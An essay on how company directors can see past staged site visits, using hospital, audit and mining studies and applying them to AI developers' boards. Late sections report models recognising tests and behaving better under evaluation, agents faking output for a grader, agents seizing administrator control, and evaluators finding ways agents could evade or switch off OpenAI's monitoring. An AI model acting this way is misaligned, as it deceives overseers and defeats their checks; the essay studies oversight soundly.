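China has gone further than most countries in trying to get directors to spend time at the companies they oversee. Since September 2023 it has required independent directors of listed companies to work on site for at least 15 days a year. The China Securities Regulatory Commission's 2023 rule also requires them to report every year how long they spent on site and what they did. Companies must arrange site visits or cooperate with them, and executives may not obstruct directors or hide information from them. A director who meets resistance can report it to the regulator and the stock exchange. Glass Lewis' *China's Independent Director System Faces Reforms* notes that the reform also cut the number of listed companies where a person can serve as an independent director from five to three.

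The rule gives directors a reason to look beyond the board papers, because China's regulator can consider what a director did to verify information when it decides whether the director shares the blame for misconduct. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports. The difference is one of degree, because China also spares directors who had no sign that their company was deliberately deceiving them.

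The China Association for Public Companies (2026), the official body for listed companies, says in a briefing that the 15 days "on site" can include board and committee meetings, and conversations with auditors or customers away from the company. One director it features attended 14 board meetings and 16 committee meetings in 2025, which could have filled much of the quota without a workplace visit. The association also warns that reading papers and listening to managers at meetings may not be enough for directors to do their job.

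The briefing reprints parts of 27 directors' annual reports as good examples, five of them to illustrate on-site work. One director spent several days at the subsidiaries of a port company and advised on attracting cargo, cutting costs and using spare capacity. Another reported exactly 15 days on site, and found that the company had guaranteed loans of 34 million yuan (about $5 million) for a former subsidiary without promptly taking the matter to the board or disclosing it. The rule is meant to produce such discoveries, but the association's short summary below the director's account omits this one and praises the director for confirming that there were no improper guarantees.

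An official body selected these reports as models, so they don't show what a typical director does with the 15 days. *Do corporate site visits affect the informational role of independent directors?*, by Cao, Wang and Lee, comes closest to a test. Chinese companies must disclose independent directors' site visits and their opinions on company decisions, and the study combines the two. Directors who made visits learned more about the company, and passed more of that information on to the market, than directors who did not.

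This study comes closer than any other here to testing whether directors learn more by visiting in person. Its main weakness is that the visits were not randomly assigned. Diligent directors probably visit more and also read their board papers more carefully, and a company with nothing to hide may be more willing to invite them. The study also measures information useful to investors, and a director on a factory tour could learn a great deal about next year's sales without learning anything about the risk of an explosion.

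Studies of visits by outsiders have had mixed results. Broadstock, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Do Corporate Site Visits Constrain Real Earnings Management?*, studied visits by investors, analysts and journalists to companies listed in Shenzhen. They linked the visits to less real earnings management, the practice of changing business operations to reach a profit target, for example by cutting research spending just before the end of the year.

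Liu, Lü and Ruan (2021) found nearly the opposite when they studied the published accounts of Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2019. After visits, companies adjusted their results upwards and disclosed less about risks in their annual reports. The researchers argue that visits bring more attention from analysts and journalists, which puts managers under more pressure to look successful, and that managers respond by making their reports look more favourable. The effect was stronger where executives were better paid.

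Both findings could be right, since a visitor may notice an idle laboratory but not an optimistic accounting estimate. Directors are not analysts, and managers have different reasons to impress them. Still, the second study raises the possibility that visits could make written reports worse, which advocates of visits rarely consider. A safety team that expects directors to judge it on the impression it makes might become more guarded about what it puts in writing.

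### Walkrounds at a Houston hospital

Good workplaces may attract more visits, a problem that random assignment addresses. In *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005) divided a 711-bed teaching hospital in Houston into 23 units, then randomly assigned 11 to walkrounds and left the other 12 to carry on as usual.

Six vice presidents and assistant vice presidents visited units they already supervised, about once every four weeks for three visits. They arranged each 30- to 60-minute visit with the unit's manager beforehand. The executive told staff that their comments would stay confidential and that nobody would be held responsible for revealing a mistake. The questions included whether there had been any near misses and what was likely to harm the next patient. At the end, the executive asked everyone to tell two absent colleagues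 about the conversation, in the hope that the benefits would spread.

The researchers surveyed staff before and after the walkrounds on matters such as whether senior leaders listened to them, and converted the answers to a 100-point scale. Afterward, nurses in the visited units averaged 78.3 and those in the other units 77.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no effect on other staff, such as pharmacists.

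They did find a difference when they looked only at the 85 nurses who remembered taking part, who averaged 81.0, compared with 74.9 for nurses in the unvisited units who had not taken part. Thomas and colleagues conclude that walkrounds improve the attitudes of those who participate. But they randomised units, not nurses. The nurses who took part were mostly on the day shift, had time to attend and chose to do so, and may already have been happier with the hospital. They acknowledge this bias in their discussion, though their conclusion reads as if the question were settled.

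If the visits caused the whole six-point difference, they would have raised the average for the visited units by about two points, because about a third of the nurses who answered the survey there had taken part. The two groups of units already differed by 2.2 points by chance before the first visit. With only 23 units in the trial, a benefit of about two points could therefore have gone undetected, but the results are no reason to expect a large one.

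The executives heard about illegible medication orders, junior doctors who needed closer supervision, and beds with frayed cords and faulty wheel locks. The researchers grouped such complaints into 12 themes, and the hospital dealt with eight of them before the second survey. The trial did not measure how many of the 12 were new to the executives, which a director would most want to know when deciding whether to make such visits.

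### A larger trial, with worse results

*The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2013) tested a more demanding programme in 24 hospitals, drawn at random from a random sample of 92 American hospitals. The other 68 served as the comparison group. The programme began in January 2005 and ran for 18 months.

Each cycle of the programme lasted about three months and covered one work area, such as an emergency department. Four senior managers, typically including the chief executive, each spent 30 minutes to two hours there watching a different person or process. They then held an open meeting with staff about safety. Afterwards they met the area's manager and some of the staff to discuss the problems, decide what to do and assign responsibility. The last step was to carry out the repairs and tell staff about them.

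Before and after the programme, nurses rated from 1 to 5 whether quality and safety were improving. The average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the visited areas and stayed at 3.8 in comparable areas of the other hospitals. After adjusting for factors such as hospital size and a low starting score, Tucker and Singer found that the change was 0.17 points worse in the visited areas than in the comparison areas. The difference is small, about a quarter of the usual variation in how much the visited areas changed, but the programme was meant to raise the score.

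The comparison has weaknesses. Four of the 24 hospitals did not complete the programme, 20 of the 68 comparison hospitals did not return the second survey, and only 39% of the staff surveyed answered it. The trial also measured nurses' opinions, because the hospitals refused to share their records of safety incidents. When Tucker and Singer later used public data on outcomes such as deaths and readmissions, they found no significant effect in either direction. The trial is much better evidence that visits can disappoint staff than that they make patients less safe.

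### Why asking without fixing may backfire

Tucker and Singer think the visits raised expectations that the hospitals then failed to meet. On average, a work area identified 19 problems and took action on 11. Staff who had described one of the other problems to the chief executive in person could see that nothing had happened, and some probably concluded that the visit had been for show. One hospital's safety officer told the researchers that unresolved problems became "a bone of contention". The manager of another hospital's emergency department spent the entire staff meeting ranking problems by importance, which left no time to discuss solutions, and the department recorded none.

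By contrast, the chief operating officer of a third hospital watched nurses trying to prepare medicines in a room too small for two people. He would probably have thought a written complaint about the room trivial, but he said the difficulty was obvious "when you actually see them doing the process". The hospital moved the medication room and had one of the largest improvements in the trial.

The researchers looked for what separated the areas that improved from those that got worse. Areas did better when a senior manager took responsibility for more of the problems, and when more of the problems they solved were easy ones, which staff could fix within 30 days. Going from no problems assigned to a senior manager to all of them was associated with a gain of 0.79 points, and going from no easy problems among those solved to all easy ones was associated with a gain of about 1 point. Few hospitals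 were near those extremes. A more typical difference between areas, about a quarter of the full range, would mean a gain of about 0.2 to 0.3 points. The paper attributes the full gains to differences of that typical size, so it overstates their effect roughly fourfold.

These patterns are much weaker evidence than the main result because the hospitals chose which problems to solve and who would be responsible. Areas with energetic managers may have improved for other reasons. The finding about easy problems also comes from only 24 work areas in eight hospitals.

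In the same paper, the share of problems that an area solved had no clear relationship with whether its nurses thought things were improving. One would expect a relationship if broken promises were the whole explanation. Perhaps nurses responded more to seeing a few quick repairs, or to knowing that someone powerful was in charge, than to how many problems were solved overall. More visits were also associated with slightly lower scores, though that link was weak enough to be chance.

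Sexton, who also worked on the Houston trial, led a later survey on what happens after a visit. *Providing feedback following Leadership WalkRounds* (Sexton and colleagues, 2018) associates a better safety culture, higher employee engagement and less burnout with feedback, meaning that leaders go back and tell staff what they did about the concerns raised. This supports Tucker and Singer's explanation, but the survey can't show which came first. A unit with a conscientious manager is also likely to have both prompt feedback and contented staff.

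In earlier studies that Tucker and Singer reviewed, only two of seven hospitals that started a walkround programme kept it going for three years. Those two reported that staff saw safety more favourably, and nobody reported what happened at the other five. Hospitals are more likely to persist with a programme that is going well, so published successes probably make walkrounds look more effective than they are.

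Researchers quoted in the Harvard School of Public Health's *'Management by Walking Around' programs in hospitals may do more harm* advise organisations to act on the problems they know about instead of generating large numbers of safety reports they can't act on. A board following this advice would begin a visit by asking what happened to the concerns staff raised last time.

The advice to start with easy problems is riskier. Fixing loose cables and slow computers would be easy and would please an AI company's staff, but so would fixing the trip hazards that executives were looking for on the Deepwater Horizon. Tucker and Singer reply that major accidents usually come from several small faults lining up, so small repairs can prevent large disasters. Their argument has some force in the Hugging Face case, where nobody connected several signs that looked minor, but it is hard to choose the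 right small faults. In the trial, solving more of the highest-ranked problems had no clear effect on nurses' opinions, but areas had already solved 88% of those problems on average, so they differed too little for a fair test.

### Visits that raised a bank's sales

In *Motivating through Managing by Walking Around*, Casas-Arce, Martínez-Jerez and Moran (2019) studied a division manager at a Latin American bank who visited each of his 79 branches once in 2015, in an order that the researchers largely randomised. In the ten days after a visit, a branch's sales productivity was 10% higher than the researchers would otherwise have expected, and the gain lasted at least a month.

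The bank measured sales, which are harder to misjudge than opinions. Its employees could also respond on their own, for example by calling one more customer, whereas a nurse can't rebuild a medication room alone. Conditions favoured a large effect, since branches were competing for monthly prizes and the manager was new to the job. The researchers argue that a visit motivates people because a busy manager's time signals that their work matters. They therefore expected a stronger effect in distant branches, which took the manager longer to reach, but did not find one.

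Gaskell reports in *Visits From Senior Bosses Can Boost Motivation* that sales also rose in the days before a visit. Branches had less than a week's notice, which was evidently enough for them to change how they worked. The bank still welcomed the extra sales, but the same reaction at an AI company would be a problem for a director who wants to see an ordinary week, even if nobody intended to deceive anyone.

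Visits may therefore encourage people to do more of whatever they think the visitor values. A director who spends an afternoon with the people testing a model for dangerous abilities shows them and their managers that the tests matter, but touring the product team before a launch and congratulating everyone on the schedule may encourage the company to hurry.

### How far hospitals stand in for AI developers

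| Study | What it compared | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US survey of board chairs | Boards that did and did not prioritise quality | Hospitals' scores for care | Better where boards prioritised quality |
| Cao and colleagues | Directors who did and did not make site visits | Information acquired and passed to the market | More from those who visited |
| Thomas and colleagues | 11 visited and 12 unvisited units, chosen at random | Nurses' attitudes to safety (100-point scale) | 0.4 higher, which could easily be chance |
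| Tucker and Singer | 56 visited and 138 unvisited work areas, in hospitals chosen at random | Nurses' view of improvement (1 to 5) | 0.17 worse |
| Casas-Arce and colleagues | Branches around the time of randomly ordered visits | Sales | 10% higher after a visit |

Leaders' attention looks good for safety in the weaker studies, which compare attentive boards with inattentive ones, or directors who visit with those who don't. When researchers chose the workplaces at random, the average effect on staff's views of safety was about zero or slightly negative. The studies don't all measure the same thing, so this difference could be a coincidence, but it would also be expected if good organisations tend to have both attentive leaders and good results.

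The studies are more consistent about how any benefit arises. Leaders seem to affect a workplace through what managers and staff do afterwards, such as tracking infections, moving a medication room or selling more insurance.

The hospital trials tested whether visits improved staff's opinions, but a director of an AI company visits mainly to find out what the reports leave out. A visit could do that well even if it annoyed everyone, and a friendly visitor could reassure staff without learning anything. The trials' results, good or bad, therefore don't show how much the visiting executives discovered.

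The visitors also differed from independent directors in that they ran the hospitals, so they could order a repair on the spot. An independent director who took personal charge of fixing a testing problem would be doing a manager's job. A director can get most of the same effect by asking a named executive to fix the problem by a set date, then checking with the person who raised it, rather than relying on the executive, to learn whether the fix worked.

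Smaller teams are probably an advantage for the AI company, because a director could plausibly meet most of a safety evaluation team in a few visits. In Houston, the benefits did not spread much beyond the people in the room, and the night shift never met the visitors. But nurses see the patients who suffer from a bad process and can tell an executive what is going wrong today, while an AI researcher may only suspect that a test was too easy. A director would therefore need to ask more specific questions than the ones on the Houston list.

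The lesson about follow-up transfers most easily to AI developers because it depends on how people react when someone asks for their concerns and then ignores them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send monthly updates to employees who formally report a serious danger. It doesn't cover doubts that a researcher mentions informally to a visiting director, and a researcher who hears nothing back may not mention the next one.

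An AI company's board could also measure something the hospital trials left out, namely how often board papers omit something important. A director or technical adviser could make the internal auditors' comparison of test logs with board papers for a random sample of the year's safety evaluations. They would need to write down their findings from the logs before seeing each paper, so that the paper didn't influence where they looked. Even a dozen evaluations would give the directors some idea of how much they were missing.

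## Whether visits are staged

Directors who compared test logs with board papers would see what managers had left out of the papers. Hosts can also leave things out of a visit, since they usually know who is coming and what the visitor wants to see.

Hosts can stage a visit in three ways. They can fix or hide problems before the visitor arrives. They can choose which rooms, records and staff the visitor sees. They can also coach the people the visitor will meet, or frighten them into keeping quiet. Even if hosts do none of this, a director may see an unusually careful day, because people behave differently when someone is watching.

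Almost everyone tidies up for visitors, so a director can learn little about a host's honesty from a clean laboratory. Frightened staff are a far worse sign, and intimidation is much harder to study. Researchers have measured how hospitals perform during inspections and how auditors slant their readings, but the best evidence of intimidation comes from investigations into a mine explosion that killed 29 people.

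### Hospitals during inspection weeks

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. Its inspectors stay for about a week and check everything from hand-washing to medical records. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, compared patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. They studied 1.7 million admissions at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

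Among patients admitted in ordinary weeks, 7.21% died within 30 days, compared with 7.03% in inspection weeks. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions in inspection weeks. At major teaching hospitals, the rate was 6.41% in ordinary weeks and 5.93% in inspection weeks, and the adjusted gap was 0.38 points, or about one fewer death per 260 admissions.

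Hospitals do not choose the week of an inspection, and the two groups of patients were similar, so this comparison is much closer to a randomised trial than a comparison of attentive and inattentive boards is. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the data are consistent with any gap from 0.01 to 0.22 points. When the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times as a check, the real fall in deaths was larger than 99.5% of the changes from the shuffled dates.

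Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Infection rates and most other safety measures inspectors care about did not clearly change. According to Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers think clinicians were more vigilant, much as drivers slow down when they see a police car, and the improvement faded soon after the inspectors left. Jena had thought the disruption might make care worse. The result is mild evidence against the worry that visitors distract people from dangerous work, though a hospital ward can probably handle a distraction better than a drilling crew during a pressure test.

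The effect occurred even though the inspectors arrived unannounced. Staff know when inspectors are in the building, and hospitals often train them in "survey readiness", according to AcademyHealth, a health research organisation. A surprise visit stops hosts from preparing for a particular day, but they can still behave better than usual once the visitor arrives.

Inspectors who judged a hospital by its death rate during the week of their visit would have rated it only slightly too highly. Politeness, paperwork and staffing levels are easier to improve for a week than the death rate, so inspectors' impressions of those may be less accurate. At an AI company, a safety team might run its tests more thoroughly when a director is in the room. The director would learn what the team can do, which is useful, but might overestimate how thorough it usually is.

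### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Hosts can sometimes choose the visitor as well. In Gujarat, a state in western India, many of the more polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions in three seasons of the year. The factories hired and paid these auditors, as companies do with financial auditors almost everywhere. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether this distorted the readings. They worked with the state's pollution regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and randomly assigned about half of them to new rules.

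Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat readings.

The colleges also made surprise checks at a sample of plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all the pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as legal.

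Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls or ease off the boilers that day, which could explain some of this gap. But emissions vary too much for plants to come in just below the limit repeatedly. Many auditors probably took no readings at all. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000.

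Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so they already had the skill to report accurately. The plants then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

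The experiment is strong evidence that a visitor's findings depend on who hires, pays and checks the visitor. It changed all three together, so it cannot show which mattered most. A second team can also check whether an emissions reading is correct, whereas two competent people may disagree about whether a model is safe.

Still, many of the facts in a safety report are more like emissions readings, such as whether staff ran a test, how many attempts they made and what the model scored. The random comparison of test logs with board papers would check these facts. AI developers that choose their own evaluators and set the evaluators' terms have something like Gujarat's old system, although a research group with a reputation to protect has less reason to sell a clean result than an audit firm competing on price.

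### The Upper Big Branch mine

On April 5, 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, which belonged to a subsidiary of Massey Energy. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration interviewed 269 people, reviewed about 88,000 pages of documents, and found that the company had tidied up for inspectors, chosen which records they saw, and intimidated people who might have talked to them.

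Federal law forbids warning mine workers that inspectors are coming. At the Upper Big Branch mine, security guards announced inspectors as soon as they reached the front gate, and the operators knew this was illegal, according to the West Virginia Record's *Conviction of former Montcoal security chief affirmed by Fourth Circuit*. Dispatchers testified that they had to pass the warning underground or face consequences. Crews then fixed or hid hazards while the inspectors traveled to the coal face. The company also changed the airflow in areas where inspectors planned to go.

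The mine's superintendent, Gary May, was sentenced to 21 months in prison after admitting that he gave warnings in code phrases and had a record book falsified. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Upper Big Branch Mine Superintendent Sentenced To Prison* lists what he hid, including poor airflow, piles of loose coal and a shortage of rock dust, the crushed stone that stops coal dust from exploding. MSHA concluded that with enough rock dust the first small explosion would not have spread through the mine. The staging therefore hid at least one of the hazards that killed the miners.

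The mine had to record every hazard in an official book, which inspectors relied on. The company kept a second set of books on production and maintenance that listed hazards missing from the official one, and it did not show this second set to inspectors or miners. MSHA also found that the mine had twice as many accidents in 2009 as it had reported.

Miners testified that managers told them raising safety concerns would put their jobs at risk. When a foreman stopped production to fix the ventilation, someone overheard the subsidiary's president threatening to dismiss the whole crew. MSHA runs a free hotline for anonymous complaints, but in about four years it received none about conditions underground at Upper Big Branch.

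Even so, inspectors identified 549 violations at the mine in 2009 alone, according to the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *US v. Donald Blankenship* (2017). The inspections were useful despite advance warning because the mine had too many problems to hide in the time available. This fits the earlier probability example, in which announced visits still find some lapses, although a clean visit provides little reassurance.

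The same ruling shows that the staging did not deceive Donald Blankenship, Massey's chairman and chief executive. He received daily reports of the violations, and a senior safety official warned him about the risks. The executive in charge of the mine had told a grand jury that Blankenship said it was "cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines". A jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety laws and acquitted him of the other charges. Better visits would not have helped a board whose chairman already knew the mine was constantly breaking safety rules and, on the jury's view, chose production over safety.

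Upper Big Branch was an extreme case, but tip-offs continued at other mines. About two years later, a truck driver radioed another West Virginia mine to warn that inspectors had arrived, according to ISHN's *Illegal and advance notice of mine inspections still going on and on*. In 2022 a coal company told a federal appeals court that it had told miners only that MSHA was "at the mine", not that an inspection was under way. The court rejected the argument, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. These individual cases don't show how common the practice is.

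### Visitors who hear what they expect

Hospital walkrounds are much gentler than mine inspections, and visitors who learn little from them are often partly to blame. A widely used guide recommends scheduling walkrounds months in advance, which is convenient for executives and gives everyone time to prepare.

*Walkrounds in practice* (Dixon-Woods, Martin and colleagues, 2014) drew on 82 interviews in England's National Health Service. Hospitals had made small, practical changes to walkrounds that sometimes altered their character. Some executives found the visits more useful when they widened them to learn about more than specific safety problems. The researchers warn that this could turn the visits into surveillance, which would alienate staff and give executives "fallible insights". Staff who think they are being inspected have reason to say less, so directors who widen their visits in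 this way could learn less about safety.

Other researchers interviewed 11 senior leaders and 33 front-line staff at two large teaching hospitals with long-established walkround programmes. Leaders acknowledged that they often controlled the conversation, decided what counted as a safety problem, and sometimes steered staff towards topics they had picked beforehand. Some thought they understood safety better than the staff did, and a few described staff concerns as "stupid". Leaders tended to treat being seen on the ward as the purpose of the visit, and some front-line staff had noticed this.

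In effect, these leaders were staging their own visits. The executives on the Deepwater Horizon did something similar when they asked about hand injuries. Interviews at two hospitals can't show how widespread the habit is, and leaders may behave better or worse than their interviews suggest. But a director can easily guard against it by letting staff speak first and writing down what they say before asking prepared questions.

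Visitors also limit what they see by when they visit. *Health system bottlenecks hindering provision of supportive and dignified maternity care* reports that supervisors visited public maternity wards in Pakistan during the morning shift and seldom in the evening or at night. They checked supplies, attendance and cleanliness but paid little attention to how staff treated patients. At an AI company, automated test runs that continue over a weekend would be the equivalent of the night shift. OpenAI's responders discovered on a holiday weekend that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system.

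### Demonstrations and models that recognise tests

Most of what a director could watch at an AI company is a demonstration. Staff choose the model, the task and the version of the safeguards, and have probably tried the demonstration beforehand to make sure it works. They may just want to avoid wasting the board's time. A demonstration of a safeguard will naturally feature an attack that it blocks. Directors would learn more by asking to see an attack that got through, or by choosing the task themselves from a list of all the tests staff ran that month.

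Unlike a refinery, a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, and researchers have warned that more capable models are better at this. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its models' possible awareness of evaluations is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, which drew on a Reuters report. Lawyers write the risk sections of a prospectus to cover everything that might go wrong, so the statement does not show how often the problem occurs. But it would be odd for a company to tell investors this if its own safety staff thought the problem was trivial.

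Clinicians may have been more careful during inspection week without meaning to mislead anyone. A model could also behave better in a test than in real use without any plan to deceive. Whether or not the difference is deliberate, it would mislead a director in much the same way.

A model's ability to recognise tests could also make a company's figures improve when its behaviour has not. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 5% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests, and never takes the shortcut when it recognises a test. Staff would see the shortcut about 10 times in 1,000 tests, compared with about 50 times in 1,000 real tasks. If the next version recognised 96% of tests, they would see it only twice. The board papers would show the problem shrinking by four-fifths, while customers would encounter it as often as before. Directors therefore need to see, alongside the score, the share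 of tests that the model seemed to recognise.

In the Hugging Face incident, agents faked output for an imaginary grader, which is close to tidying up for an inspector. Investigators caught them by reading records of an unplanned situation. Records of real use are therefore a useful check on test results, but only if the company logs the activity.

There is no clear public evidence that managers have staged a visit or a demonstration for the directors of an AI company. Managers ran the GPT-4 demonstration that OpenAI's board saw in 2022, but arranging a demonstration isn't the same as misleading the audience. The disputes between OpenAI's former directors and Sam Altman concerned what he told them or left out, not what he showed them. The lack of evidence tells us little about how often staging happens, because directors hardly ever describe their visits in public, and those who saw a well-staged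 one would not know it was staged.

### Ways to see past the staging

An unannounced visit works only if nobody can send a warning. Inspectors from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration developed a technique called "capture the phones", in which one of them stays on the surface and monitors calls while the rest go underground, according to Pit & Quarry's *What qualifies as ‘advance notice’ under the Mine Act?*. A director who arrived unannounced at an AI company could not stop staff from warning each other by instant message. The director would have little reason to try, because staff would find it much harder to rewrite last month's logs than to change their behavior. It would be more useful to pick one evaluation at random during the visit and ask to see everything about it that afternoon.

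The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that surprise checks help, at least alongside other changes. The auditors knew that a college might repeat any of their readings, though the chance was only one in five. A board with little time could do the same, because thoroughly checking a few unpredictably chosen items may also discourage false reporting on the rest.

The evidence for letting visitors choose whom to meet is thinner. At Upper Big Branch, guards and dispatchers knew about the advance warnings of inspections, and few visitors to a mine would think to interview them about safety. Their counterparts at an AI company might be the engineer on call at the weekend, the person who grants access to internal systems, or a contractor who grades the model's answers. A director who meets only the head of safety and two senior researchers would miss them. Picking names from a full staff list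 is easy and reveals little to the host about what the director suspects.

Private conversations are probably better than group ones, but privacy does not remove fear. Each executive in the Houston walkround trial promised staff confidentiality but brought the hospital's patient safety officer and a colleague from another department, according to Thomas and colleagues. *Changes in Patient Safety Culture Alongside Leadership WalkRounds in Shaqra General Hospital* warns that people at the Saudi hospital, where walkround ratings came from discussions with leaders present, may have given the answers they thought would look good. The miners at Upper Big Branch had an anonymous hotline but did not use it.

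The mine had 549 violations in one year, but its hotline received no complaints in four years, which suggests that miners may have been afraid to use it. Directors of an AI company could likewise compare the number of incidents in the logs with the number of concerns staff have raised. The quarterly updates under SB 53 would give them part of the count of staff concerns. If the logs contain many incidents but the reports stay empty for a long time, directors would have good reason to go and talk to staff.

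Directors should prefer the records that staff keep for their own work, such as run logs, bug reports and message channels, over anything staff write for a reviewer. At Upper Big Branch, the official book, which the company wrote for inspectors, left out hazards that the production and maintenance books included, presumably because managers needed accurate information to run the mine. Even the guards routinely logged the illegal warnings. The security chief later had the logs thrown into a dumpster, where the FBI found them, and he went to prison for that and for lying to investigators.

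The drawback is the amount of material to read, though AI models may help. Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft of its risk report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure that a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's own work. That is a serious conflict of interest, and Anthropic also decided what the model could read. But the method would suit a board. Directors could set the questions themselves, ask for a model from a different developer, and have a person check a sample of the findings against the original messages.

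People should find it harder to keep up an act during a longer visit, although these studies didn't measure how long they take to relax. Joint Commission inspectors stay at a hospital for about a week, and patients admitted during that week were less likely to die, so a director's two-day visit is unlikely to outlast the effect. Even a long stay doesn't guarantee understanding, as happened with the resident inspector at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

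A second visit may be a better use of a director's time than a longer first one. The hospitals' improvement did not last, so a visitor who returned a few weeks later would have seen something closer to normal. A director who returns can also check whether a repair has lasted and whether the staff who spoke up last time are still there. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident understood it much better after they went back.

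A clinician at one of the Pakistani facilities suggested sending in mystery patients to see how staff treat people when no supervisor is around. A board could similarly have an outside tester use the company's product through an ordinary customer account, without telling the safety team. This would also help with models that recognise tests, provided the tester's requests looked like a real customer's.

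### Why directors might still announce a visit

Advance notice lets staff find the right records, make sure the person who ran the test is at work, and think about what they want to say. Busy directors are also much more likely to make a scheduled visit than a spontaneous one.

Tidying up can also make a company safer, whatever the motive. A safety team might hear that directors will look at its backlog of unresolved incidents and clear half of it beforehand. Hospital accreditation relies partly on this kind of preparation. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of published research, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits and five did not, and none found that accreditation did harm overall. Many of these studies compare hospitals that met the standards well with hospitals that did not, and the first group may have been better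 run to begin with. *Patient mortality drops during inspections*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that after the study of inspection weeks, the Joint Commission urged hospitals to treat every week like inspection week. The advice is sensible, but it implies that many hospitals don't already do this.

Surprise visits can also damage trust. A researcher who has done nothing wrong may resent a director who appears unannounced and asks for the logs, and may be less willing to volunteer a doubt afterwards. This matters more for independent directors, who depend heavily on what people choose to tell them, than for mine inspectors, who can issue citations whether or not anyone talks to them.

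Directors can get most of the benefits of both announced and unannounced visits by announcing the date and choosing what to look at only when they arrive. Staff would know weeks ahead that two directors were coming to look at evaluations, but not which evaluation the directors would pick or which team members they would meet. Staff could still prepare, but only by getting all their evaluations into good order.

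## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let embedded evaluators stay for weeks or months, while a director's visit is likely to last a day or two. The evaluators have far more time and technical skill than most directors, so their findings give some idea of what company reports leave out. Most have only just started, but METR has already published two pieces of work based on unusually deep access, and readers can compare both with what the companies had said.

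### METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring

From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research looked for ways around the software that OpenAI uses to monitor its staff's AI agents. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story published by CNA, they could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

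METR found a flaw in OpenAI's internal monitoring system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* also reports that two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents, and that OpenAI's coding agents could in principle get past safety restrictions and do anything the person running them could do. The news coverage does not report that any agent had used these methods.

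The researchers also estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, which left 6% to 25% outside the system. The wide range suggests that even people who could read the code found it hard to tell how much the software covered. METR reported that the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the testing began.

OpenAI was already expanding the system during the test, and it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not checked the fixes.

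A director who relied on OpenAI's public account would have known that monitoring was incomplete. But OpenAI had said in August that its monitoring covered many of the largest training runs, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding about training unless the two were describing different systems. OpenAI also did not suggest in August that an agent might be able to turn the monitoring off.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may have known more than the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the test, but the researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee read the full report.

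Two people working normal days for three weeks put in about 240 hours, almost exactly what the average public-company director spends on board work in a year. Few directors could have found these flaws even with more time, and managers might not have found them either. METR describes the vulnerabilities as novel. In March 2026, it published a similar three-week test at Anthropic, in which one of its staff found several vulnerabilities that it also describes as novel.

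### What Anthropic's public risk report understated

METR's second project examined how quickly Anthropic's models are improving and how much of the improvement comes from AI doing the research. If AI is speeding up its own development, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than a company's safety plans allow for. METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News.

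METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speedup could show others how to go faster.

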